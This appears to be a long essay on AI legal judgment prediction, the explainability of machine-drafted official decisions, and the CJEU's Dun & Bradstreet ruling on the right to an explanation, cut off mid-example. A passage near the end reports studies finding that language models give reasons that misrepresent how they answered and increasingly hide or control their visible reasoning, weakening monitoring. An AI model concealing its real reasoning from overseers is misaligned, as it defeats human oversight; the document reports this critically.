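Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, applied neural networks to about 11,500 cases, training on those up to 2013 and testing on later ones. They measured success by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a program finds most of the cases in a category and puts few others there. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 40. The older word-counting method scored 72, and the best network, built on the early language model BERT, scored 82. Predicting which article the state had violated was harder, with a best score of 60.

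Chalkidis and colleagues also checked whether the networks were using names and places. When they replaced these with neutral labels, the best score fell by about two points. In a case about a police beating, one network gave weight to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. The researchers concluded that such highlighting was far from a justification lawyers could trust.

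### Facts written after the decision

All these programs read the facts sections of finished judgments. Court staff draft these sections during the proceedings but do not finalise them until the judges have decided, so they may emphasise whatever supports the result. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this risk but thought it was limited because national courts have usually established the facts already and the parties seldom dispute them. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that the text Aletras and colleagues gave their program also still included some of the Court's own arguments, which referred to the outcome.

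Medvedeva and colleagues distinguish classifying existing judgments from forecasting future ones. To test forecasting, they used the summaries that the Court sends to governments when it asks them to respond to a complaint, often years before it decides. They trained programs on either these summaries or the facts in the eventual judgments, using the same set of cases. Medvedeva and McBride report that the best program's F1 score was 92 with the facts from the judgments and 64 with the summaries.

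Leakage of the outcome may not explain the whole gap, because an early summary contains only the applicant's version of events and so also gave the program less information. But a lawyer with a pending case has similarly limited information, so the score of 64 is a better guide to what she could expect. Only 12 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed used data suitable for predicting a future decision. They criticize the hand-built model of Article 6 on similar grounds.

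In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the leakage separately, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their best simple program used 5,000 three-word phrases from case summaries to predict whether a claimant won, lost or got some other result. They identified 200 phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and ran the program with and without them.

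| Phrases the program could use | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 give-away phrases | 56.1 |
| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in the test | 60.9 |
| None of the 200, even in training | 61.6 |

Doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries, so the 200 phrases alone were enough to outscore them. Yet the program scored almost as well when it learned without those phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that finished judgments are still usable as data if researchers check them for leaks.

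The list of phrases is too rough to support much optimism, though. A language model generated it, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the model on only 53% of them. One phrase that supposedly reveals the result, "unauthorised deduction from", is also how a claimant would ordinarily describe a claim for unpaid wages. The retrained program may therefore have lost some legitimate information and kept other clues to the result.

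### A single word that changed the prediction

Leaks can also come from how researchers assemble their data. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases in the 2019 data were applications the Court had declared inadmissible, for example because they arrived too late. These cases were labelled "no violation", although the Court had never considered whether there was one.

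Almost all inadmissible cases opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. For the other cases, the dataset left out the section containing this information. The word "represented" was therefore a strong sign of "no violation". When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case where the Court had found a violation, the networks' prediction changed.

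Paragraph numbers were another clue, because they started lower in the inadmissible cases. A network trained with the numbers scored 81, but only 51 when the researchers removed them from the test cases. A network trained without them scored 83. Networks can evidently reach about the same score using different clues, so a judge cannot tell from the score which clues a network used.

Santosh and colleagues then asked an expert on the Court to pick out words that predicted the outcome but had no legal relevance. They retrained the network so that its internal representation of a case carried as little information as possible about those words, the country involved and the length of the text. The retrained network predicted outcomes about as accurately as before, and the passages it relied on were somewhat closer to those a lawyer would choose.

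### How researchers measure agreement with experts

To compare a program with a lawyer, researchers need to measure how far the two pick out the same passages. For *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues asked a legal expert to mark the paragraphs that supported the applicants' complaints in 50 cases.

Suppose the facts of a case fill ten paragraphs. The expert marks four, describing the arrest, the beating, the medical report and the prosecutor's refusal to investigate. A tool ranks all ten by their importance to the program's prediction. Since the expert marked four, the researchers look at the program's top four. These describe the beating, the medical report, the applicant's date of birth and the date of an appeal.

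agreement = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

Four paragraphs picked at random would match the expert's choice 40% of the time on average, so 50% is a poor score. It covers only a sixth of the distance from chance to full agreement:

(50 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) ≈ 17%

The same calculation puts the published results in perspective.

| Program | Agreement by chance | Agreement achieved | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
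| Chalkidis and colleagues (2021), best version | 35.1% | 53.6% | 29% |
| Santosh and colleagues, ordinary network | 36.7% | 40.1% | 5% |
| Santosh and colleagues, after all corrections | 36.7% | 46.0% | 15% |

The two studies are not directly comparable. The 2021 program had to select paragraphs before making its prediction, and it predicted which rights the applicant would invoke, which is easier than predicting who would win. Santosh and colleagues reused the same expert's markings for a program that predicted violations, assuming that the relevant paragraphs would be much the same. They knew of no study measuring how much experts agree with each other on these cases. If two lawyers agreed on only 70% of paragraphs, it would be unfair to expect a program to match either of them on 100%.

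An explanation can agree with an expert without being faithful to what the program used, so Chalkidis and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by deleting text. Their best program scored 72.8 with all the paragraphs, 70.5 with only the selected ones, and 55.9 with only the rest. The selected paragraphs mattered, but the program could still make many correct predictions without them. A litigant who wants to dispute a prediction needs both the comparison with an expert, to show whether the selected paragraphs are legally relevant, and the deletion test, to show whether the program used them.

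### A language model on freedom of expression

Recent language models can write a legal analysis along with a prediction. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 22 recent cases about freedom of expression. The Court approaches these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

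Without guidance on how to reason, the model predicted 18 of the 22 outcomes correctly (82%). It got 17 right (77%) whether it followed an expert's instructions or a method it had worked out from the Court's own guide. Always answering "violation" would also have got 17 right, because the Court had found a violation in that many cases. The model received the facts as set out in the finished judgments and a list of the precedents the Court had cited, neither of which a lawyer with a pending case would have.

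Twenty-two cases are too few to establish how accurate the model is. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 18 or fewer correct in about one in six tests of this size. OpenAI has since released stronger models. But the result does show that an accuracy of around 80% means little when most applicants win.

Three senior law students rated, from one to five, how thoroughly the model had dealt with each step. The expert's instructions raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 without improving the predictions. Across all rated answers, the average was 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, so a judge could not have used the quality of the analysis to tell which predictions to trust.

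In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, the Court accepted the restriction because staff could not reasonably check large quantities of loose pages for hidden messages. GPT-5.4 did not identify this practical problem. It wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful, which would have decided the case, but then moved on to the next step without drawing that conclusion. It also gave weight to a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. However, the facts it received did not mention that the applicant had not disputed the restriction's lawfulness.

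The students' ratings need some caution too. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present, but researchers usually correct such figures for chance with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two students each check 100 steps and each report a different two as missing, they agree on 96. Two people who each reported 2% of steps as missing at random would also agree about 96% of the time, so kappa is roughly zero. In the study, it was 0.14. Raina and colleagues attribute this low value to the model almost always including every step, which leaves raters little to disagree about. That explanation is fair, but it also means the study offers little evidence that the students could reliably recognise a missing step.

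The researchers also used three language models as raters. The models agreed with one another on thoroughness more than the students did, but their ratings matched the students' only weakly. Some mismatch was inevitable because the students' own scores varied so much. Even so, a court could not treat agreement among several models as proof that legal reasoning is sound.

### High scores without all the legal conditions

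With real judgments, nobody knows exactly which rule a program should have learned. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating fictional cases from a rule they wrote themselves. Cor Steging, Silja Renooij and Bart Verheij did this with welfare cases, and their neural networks scored highly without learning all the legal conditions.

Some arithmetic shows how that can happen. Suppose a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital has six conditions:

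- the applicant has reached pension age
- the applicant has paid enough contributions
- the applicant is married to the patient
- the applicant lives in the country
- the applicant's savings are below a limit
- the hospital is far enough away

Half the applicants in the data meet all six. The others fail at least one, and each of the 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible combinations of failures is equally common.

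Now take a program that has learned four of the conditions but ignores age and distance. It goes wrong only when an applicant meets the other four and fails on age, distance or both, which is 3 of the 63 combinations:

accuracy = 1 − ½ × (3 ÷ 63) ≈ 98%

Most people who are too young also fail some other condition, so the program rejects them anyway. A tester can expose the gap by using applicants who fail exactly one condition. If each condition accounts for a sixth of these failures, the program wrongly accepts a third of the ineligible applicants, and its accuracy drops to 83%. If all the ineligible applicants fail only the age condition, the program accepts all of them.

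Litigants often have cases of this last kind, where only one condition is in dispute. A program's average performance on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it handles that condition. A lawyer with access to the program can test this by changing only the disputed fact, much as Santosh and colleagues did with the word "represented".

### A forecast is not yet a reason

Judges have begun to encounter such programs. Daan Kolkman and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms in Dutch judging and found that the explanations were not legally meaningful. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, analyses case law and predicts outcomes. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that ADELE tells users how it works in general but cannot explain a particular prediction.

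Floris Bex and Henry Prakken argue that a forecast of what courts will do is not by itself a reason to decide that way. Their argument would apply even if a program could show that it relied on exactly the paragraphs an expert would choose. If a judge wrote only that most applicants with similar files had won, the government could fairly ask what it had done wrong in this case.

Information that a judge must ignore can make a forecast more accurate. Medvedeva and McBride mention a model of the US Supreme Court that reached an accuracy of up to 79%, partly by using data on the weather and news trends. If the weather does affect judges, a court should try to correct for it, and certainly should not cite it. Watson and colleagues, drawing on Bex and Prakken, argue that these programs are valuable less for their predictions than for the reasons that come with them.

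The best reply is that people with similar cases are entitled to similar treatment, and no judge can read thousands of earlier judgments to make sure they get it. Chalkidis and colleagues suggested in 2019 that predictions could help judges reach more consistent decisions. If nearly every similar application has succeeded and the judge is about to reject this one, either the case differs in some way that she should explain or she is making a mistake. She can't learn which from the prediction, but it is a reason to look again.

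The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the program is compared with the judge. Suppose the judge reaches the right result in 95% of cases and the program in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated.

judge right, program wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

judge wrong, program right: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

When the judge and the program disagree, the judge is right in about 83% of cases (0.19 ÷ 0.23), so following the program would usually be a mistake. But the disagreement raises her chance of being wrong from 5% to 17%, which justifies spending another hour on the file.

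She needs the earlier cases during that hour. If she finds one that she cannot distinguish from her own, she can cite it as her reason and leave the forecast out of the judgment. If the program called the cases similar because they share a stock sentence about the applicant's lawyer, they give her nothing to be consistent with. Consistency is therefore a much stronger argument for giving judges a tool that finds comparable decisions than for giving them one that only reports a percentage.

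Medvedeva and McBride, citing Bex and Prakken, argue that judges should not use forecasts even to check a decision they have already drafted, because judges should decide independently and not defer to machines. That may be too strict for a judge who has time to reconsider the decision. But for a judge with a long backlog, the easiest response to a warning that the forecast differs from her draft is to change the result to match, and nobody reading the judgment would know that she had done so.

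## A proposal to judge machine-written reasons as officials' reasons are judged

A judge who changes her result to match a forecast can still write a respectable judgment. On one view that judgment is as good as any other, because only the stated reasons matter in law, not how the decision-maker arrived at them. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) applies this view to public authorities, whose officials must give reasons much as judges must. It proposes that an authority may use a program, even an opaque one, to draft decisions if the drafts meet officials' existing duty to give reasons, and nobody would then have to explain to the applicant how the program works.

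Their example is a Danish parent who stays at home to look after a sick child. The municipality must compensate the parent for lost earnings if the child has a "serious, chronic or long-term illness", if the illness makes care at home necessary, and if it is most expedient for the mother or father to provide it. Suppose the municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious. In its letter, it must name the rule, state the relevant facts about the child and connect the two, perhaps by comparing the diagnosis with an official list. It need not describe the caseworker's brain activity or education. Olsen and colleagues think a description of a program's mathematical weights would be equally irrelevant.

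The researchers looked at Denmark, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, European Union law and European human rights law. All impose some duty to give reasons, but none requires an official to disclose everything behind a decision. Officials must give fuller reasons the more a decision affects someone's life and the more discretion they have. The researchers see no need for a stricter rule just because a program helped make the decision.

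The proposal is for areas where officials decide many similar cases on paper, such as benefits, land use and consumer complaints. Deciding an appeal from a written file is fairly similar, but a trial judge's job of deciding which witness to believe is much less so.

### The blind test

The researchers call their safeguard an administrative Turing test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine shows it can think if a questioner cannot tell its typed answers from a person's. The administrative version has five steps:

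1. The authority gives the same application to a caseworker and to a program that has learned from earlier decisions.
2. The caseworker and the program each produce a draft decision with reasons.
3. A senior official receives both drafts without knowing which is which.
4. The official chooses the draft that decides the case more convincingly and explains it better to the applicant, then finalises and signs it.
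5. The signed decision joins the data from which the program learns.

The authority may use the program only while the official cannot readily tell its drafts from the caseworkers'.

In a simpler variant, the authority divides the applications at random, so that each gets only one draft. Either way, people keep writing some of the decisions. If the program learned only from its own output, or never learned anything new, it would go on repeating old practice. If doctors started to diagnose a condition differently, for example, caseworkers would adjust long before a program that had stopped learning.

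The paired-draft variant saves the authority little work because a caseworker still has to draft every decision. Dividing the applications saves about half the drafting but loses the comparison, which may be the most valuable part of the test.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 applications come from fathers. The caseworkers refuse 60 of them. The program refuses the same 60 and 30 more, but treats mothers exactly as the caseworkers do. In each extra refusal, it writes that care by the father is not the most expedient solution. Because that is a real legal condition and the letters read well, an official who sees only the program's draft has no reason to be suspicious. If she sees the caseworkers' decisions alongside the program's, she will find 30 disagreements, all about fathers.

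She will find nothing if the program learned its prejudice from the caseworkers. The official's task in the test is also a weak check, because she picks the more convincing draft, and a draft can be convincing whatever produced it.

### The argument from opaque brains

Critics call the reasoning behind the proposal the universal inscrutability argument. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody can follow the physical process in an official's brain that leads to a decision.
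2. The law accepts the decision anyway if the official's stated reasons connect the facts to the law.
3. The law therefore requires justifying reasons, and no account of the process.
4. A program's calculation is likewise only a process that leads to a decision.
5. So if a program's draft contains justifying reasons as good as an official's, the authority has done its duty and owes no further explanation.

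Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, argue that the mind is more opaque than a learning program. Engineers know in general how such a program works, because they designed it to look for patterns in data, while psychologists have only a rough idea of how people decide.

Brożek and colleagues think the usual worry about black boxes mixes up four problems. They dismiss the first, opacity, for the reason just given. The second, strangeness, is more lasting. People explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and intentions, so a colleague's decision seems understandable even when nobody knows what caused it, while a program's decision does not. The third, unpredictability, is awkward because people dislike surprising answers. Yet they use these programs in the hope of finding better answers than their own, and those are bound to surprise them. The fourth is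 justification, which they think stops being a problem once the law lets someone construct the justification after the decision.

Brożek and colleagues' case against opacity compares two kinds of knowledge. Learning that the program looks for patterns doesn't help a refused parent, who wants to know which pattern counted against her. They accept that often nobody can tell her. If a caseworker had refused her, she could have asked him why. He might have been mistaken about his own reasons, but he would usually have had some idea.

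### Reasons the official actually considered

The legal dispute is mostly about the third step. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, agree that a description of someone's brain would be useless to a court. But they think the argument leaves out motivating reasons, the reasons an agency really considered, which are not brain processes. They argue that administrative law is concerned with these reasons. People can usually report them, and lawyers can examine what they report.

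Their main example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The US Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying this would help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that asking the question could be reasonable, but found that his stated reason was a pretext and sent the matter back to the department. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications". Had the Court considered only the quality of the stated reason, the Secretary should have won.

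Two of the Copenhagen researchers, Slosser and Olsen (2025), replied in July 2025 with *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*. They say they never thought brain processes could justify anything. In their view, an official's personal motives are hidden and may have nothing to do with the legal justification for the decision. The reasons that count are the institution's, and an official who is asked to elaborate reconstructs the municipality's reasons rather than her own. If a program can supply such reasons as well as people can, Slosser and Olsen see no further requirement. They add that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour, so an opaque program might even be preferable.

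This is a good answer when the motives are private. A caseworker may have refused the parent partly because he was in a bad mood, but if the medical file shows a mild illness, the parent has no legal complaint. The answer is poor for the census case, where the Secretary was acting for the institution and the Court still compared the department's official reason with its real one. The fathers' case is more like the census case. Even if no one at the municipality dislikes fathers, the municipality refuses them more often than it would without the program, and it gives them a different reason.

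The existing duty may also be stricter than its defenders assume. Olsen and colleagues themselves report that Danish law requires reasons to be truthful, and that EU law requires them to contain the considerations that "determined the decision". If the program refused an application because the applicant was a father, even a well-written letter that gives the most expedient care as the reason does not meet that standard.

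Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend justifying reasons by analogy with appeals. An American appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, is too favourable to the police, but she ignores the suspicion and reviews the reasons in the judgment. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu concede in a footnote, however, that evidence of a bribe would matter.

They treat the exception as extreme, but it weakens their argument more than they allow. A bribed judge can write flawless reasons, so the objection to his judgment must be about his motive. A more accurate account is that appeal judges presume a trial judge meant what he wrote, and look behind the text when someone produces strong evidence that he didn't. US courts treat agencies similarly and, as Sarid and Ben-Zvi note, may look past the official record after a strong showing of bad faith.

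This safeguard could work against a program, although Sarid and Ben-Zvi think it is useless there because a program cannot act in bad faith. The 30 extra refusals would be strong evidence that the letters do not contain the real reason, and a court could respond to them as it would to evidence against an official. However, the fathers would need access to the figures, and the Copenhagen proposal does not require anyone to give it to them.

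Babic and colleagues want people to justify the whole distribution of outcomes, or the procedure that led to it, which takes more than a well-written letter. They imagine a program that ranks 100 patients for kidney transplants. It places 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Explaining Tom's position would not show whether the ranking is acceptable. By their standard, the municipality would have to defend its 90 refusals of fathers as a group.

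### When the law allows more than one answer

Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* criticizes the fourth step's comparison between programs and brains. It imagines two creatures that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian calculates this from the position of every particle in the universe, and the syntax monster from statistical patterns in existing texts. Each produces an excellent opinion ordering Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. But if Tom asked the Martian for the real basis of the order, it could only say that, given the arrangement of the particles, a human judge would have written the same thing. Afrouzi thinks Tom could then dismiss the order. An economic forecast, by contrast, would be no worse if the syntax monster wrote it, because everyone expects forecasts to rest on correlations.

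Afrouzi argues against the law professor Eugene Volokh, who holds that if AI judges learn to write persuasive opinions, there will be little reason to prefer human judges. Afrouzi also thinks that people who compare programs with brains have matched the wrong things. In his view, neurons correspond to the electricity in a computer's circuits, and a program's statistics should be compared with a judge's conscious reasoning, which can start from a rule or a precedent.

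His most useful point is that good written reasons are much weaker evidence that a decision was proper when the court could have defended either result, because equally good reasons were available for the opposite decision. Such cases are common, and in them the loser has to accept the outcome because of how the court chose it. The glue dispute was one, since neither precedent was binding. When a municipality refuses a parent whose child plainly has a cold, the letter contains everything that matters, but the parent has more reason to ask what decided the case if the illness is borderline.

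Afrouzi's general conclusion is harder to accept. He sets a low standard, which even a judge who mechanically applies rules would meet, but claims that no AI system could meet it. The hand-built model of Article 6 applies rules openly, so it seems to meet that standard. Afrouzi limits his argument to programs that learn from data, but he defines these as machines that only find correlations. Even if a program's answers changed whenever the legally relevant facts changed, and never otherwise, he would still say that it was not following the law, so no experiment could prove him wrong.

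The Copenhagen proposal avoids part of the objection because a senior official signs each decision. Afrouzi replies that the machine's decision is redundant if the official considers the case afresh, and that a tired or overworked official will simply approve it. The first claim is exaggerated, since a draft that finds the right precedents saves time even for an official who decides independently. But an official who receives two finished drafts may well choose between them without opening the case file. An Argentine court has since ruled on a robbery conviction for which a judge had drafted the reasons with a chatbot.

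Afrouzi is troubled most by the objection that jury verdicts are valid without stated reasons. He suggests in reply that jurors decide facts, for which correlations may be good enough, or that each juror at least has her own reasons. He is not sure that either reply works.

### What is lost if reasons come too late

Suppose a caseworker is inclined to refuse a father's application. He starts to write that the mother could provide the care more easily, looks in the file for support, finds that she works abroad, and grants the application. Having to write reasons changed the result. Lord Justice Henry described this effect in the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Flannery v. Halifax Estate Agencies*, writing that the duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind". If a program decides first and writes the reasons afterwards, this benefit is lost, even though the decision letter may look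 the same.

In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach base their whole argument on this effect. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law and ask whether explanations of AI outputs given to the people affected can serve those purposes.

| Purpose | How an official's reasons serve it | Their view of an AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A better and more just decision | The official slows down and avoids results that would be hard to defend | It has little or no effect, because a program feels no such pressure |
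| Due process | The applicant learns what to dispute | It is usually an approximation that a layperson can neither read nor rely on |
| Respect for human agency | The official acts responsibly and treats the applicant as someone who can weigh reasons | It does nothing for the decision-maker, who is no longer human, and its value to the applicant is doubtful |
| The decision-maker's authority | People accept the result more readily | It works well, perhaps too well |

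They regard the last row as a danger. In one experiment they cite, people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. An explanation that serves only authority makes people accept decisions without improving the decisions.

Their verdict on due process is too harsh when applied to litigation. A layperson may not understand a chart of feature attributions, but a defence lawyer with an expert can use one, for instance to show that a COMPAS score is high mainly because the defendant is young. Language models have also made explanations far easier to read since 2023. But the explanations can still be unreliable, and readable prose makes this harder to notice.

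Brożek and colleagues describe a design that would let reasons constrain a program again. An "intuitive" part learns from past cases and proposes a decision. A "rational" part, built on legal logic, then works backwards from that decision to search for a justification. If it finds none, like the caseworker who cannot find support in the file, it can veto the decision and make the intuitive part propose another.

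The value of the veto depends on how often the rational part fails to justify a wrong decision. The rates at which Prakken and Ratsma's method found a precedent with no relevant difference give a rough idea: 96.9% for correct predictions and 93.5% for wrong ones in the customer data, and 95% and 69% in the admissions data. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the authority discards every decision without such a precedent. The share of wrong decisions among those that remain would be

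customer data: 93.5 ÷ (872.1 + 93.5) ≈ 9.7%

admissions data: 69 ÷ (855 + 69) ≈ 7.5%

The veto would therefore reduce the error rate from 10% to 9.7% or 7.5%. Neither data set is about law, and a stricter method might do better. A language model acting as the rational part would probably do worse, since it can argue for almost any result.

### Do judges and language models give their real reasons?

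Slosser and Olsen are right that people's stated reasons are often unreliable. Brożek and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that most decisions come to mind without conscious steps, and that people reason mainly to defend them afterwards. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) tested real judges and found that the judges could use ordinary legal techniques to rationalise a biased result.

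A program may sometimes be less biased than a judge. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether the materials made the defendant sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had affected the judges' decisions. The study tested one case and one model, which is now old. It suggests that a program can respond to the law more consistently than people do, but it doesn't show that the reasons a program writes are the ones that produced its decision.

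Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that language models' step-by-step reasoning can systematically misrepresent why they gave an answer. In one experiment, the correct answer to every sample question was the first option. The models then tended to choose the first option for new questions too, but gave other reasons for their choice.

Newer models have not solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining,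 the first and largest stage of a model's training. So a more capable model may well write a better draft that reveals less about how it reached the result. These studies concern the steps that models write before answering. A finished legal draft is meant to persuade, so it is even further from the process that produced the result.

The comparison with brains also hides an advantage of programs, that people can rerun them. The municipality could take the 1,000 applications, change every father to a mother and every mother to a father, and leave everything else unchanged. If 30 refusals turned into approvals, the applicant's sex had affected those decisions, whatever reason the letters gave. The same experiment is hardly possible with a caseworker, who would remember the file and notice the change. The experiment can detect only prejudices that someone thinks to test for, but it provides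 evidence about motivating reasons that is seldom available for people.

### Should programs meet a higher standard than people?

Philosophers have debated whether it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that many demands for explainable AI hold programs to a standard that human decision-makers do not meet. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, replied that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms. Afrouzi opposes AI judges but warns that an idealised picture of human judging could delay useful automation. He accepts that caution may justify a higher standard for AI, provided people argue for it openly.

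There are two good arguments for asking more of programs that draft official decisions than of officials. First, testing a program takes comparatively few resources. Second, a prejudiced caseworker harms the people whose cases he handles, whereas a flaw in a program can affect every applicant in the country, and an appeal by one of them may not reveal it. Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry that if authorities use such programs everywhere, the result will be a "re-enchantment" of public life. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they use the term to mean that people will again live under forces they cannot understand, although these forces are supposedly rational. They think more accurate and efficient services may still justify this.

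Sarid and Ben-Zvi also limit their criticism to predictions that nobody can verify when they receive them. An official can verify many of the drafts that Olsen and colleagues have in mind, for example by comparing the child's diagnosis with the list. If she does, the opacity of the program hardly matters for that decision. She cannot check in the same way whether a defendant will reoffend, so the proposal is much less suitable for bail and sentencing, even if a program writes equally good prose about those decisions.

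The amount of explanation can vary with the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) points out that a driver caught by a camera passing a red light does not need a full account of the fine. For decisions that do need reasons, Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI based automation* (2023), want authorities to be especially detailed about the information and data they used, because otherwise no person can review the decision properly. This is more than the Copenhagen researchers would require, but much less than an account of the program's calculations. A refused parent could receive a letter with impeccable reasons and not learn that they were based on last year's hospital report. If the municipality had to list the records the program used, she might notice that the latest report was missing.

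## Case C-203/22: a refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The parent in the Danish example knows only what the municipality puts in its letter. If a program had refused her without any official taking part, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, would also let her ask how the program reached its decision. What this right covered was unclear until a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month went to the EU's highest court.

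An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or renew a contract with a customer known as CK because an automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit ratings. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her how it had processed her data. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent her a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

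In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. D&B sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information D&B had sent her showed very good credit standing and so could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert said she needed the personal data D&B had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also said D&B should hand over other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court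 of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, whether the GDPR required all this.

### What the company must explain

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about her. The CJEU interpreted these words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. It began by comparing the law's language versions. The Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests that the information must be useful and the Romanian word that it must be relevant, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The court combined these meanings.

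The judges relied most on the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22 lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges concluded that the explanation is mainly meant to make contesting the decision possible. A company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to get the result.

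To meet this standard, an explanation must at least let the person understand which of her data the system used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet it, because most people could not use either to dispute a decision, even if it were completely accurate. A company also may not use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is easy to read but untrue. If the Vienna court confirmed that D&B had given the operator a different assessment from the one it described to CK, D&B would have to show her the real one and explain why the two differed. This requirement is much stricter than the Copenhagen proposal for public authorities.

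The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not answer this directly, but pointed out that she has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. That right would help her find a wrong address, but not a false account of how the program used it.

Before the ruling, national courts had often required less. According to Górski, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had accepted explanations that gave only the general weight of each factor across all cases. Courts also tended to hold that people had no right to enough detail to recalculate their own scores. The CJEU's ruling still allows the second position, since it does not entitle everyone to the formula. But general weights alone no longer seem sufficient, because they do not show how the company reached its result in a particular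 person's case.

Few people would litigate over a €10-a-month phone contract for as long as CK did. More than five years passed between her win in Austria and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what information D&B owed her.

### Who sees a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because it requires the person's interests to be weighed against the company's in each case. A company that wants to keep part of an explanation secret must give that part to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to data about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Protecting a secret may justify limiting what the person is told, but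 not withholding all information.

This gives the company more protection than the order in *Pickett*, which let the defence's own expert examine the code. It also leaves CK dependent on officials who may not know what to look for. An authority that holds the formula could check whether D&B's explanation is true, but the CJEU described the authority's task only as deciding what to disclose. In *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, published on Mondaq, the law firm A&O Shearman expects more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should consult them.

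### One refused loan

The CJEU mentioned one method that the Vienna court might accept. D&B could tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. An invented loan application shows what this method adds to a list of weights, and what both leave out. A bank's program computes

score = 100 − 25 (if under 25) − 20 (if many people in the district have unpaid debts) − 5 × (moves in the last three years) − 20 (if there is an unpaid bill on record)

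and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 45. The applicant is 24, lives in such a district and has moved twice. Her record shows an unpaid phone bill, although she paid it last year.

her score = 100 − 25 − 20 − 10 − 20 = 25

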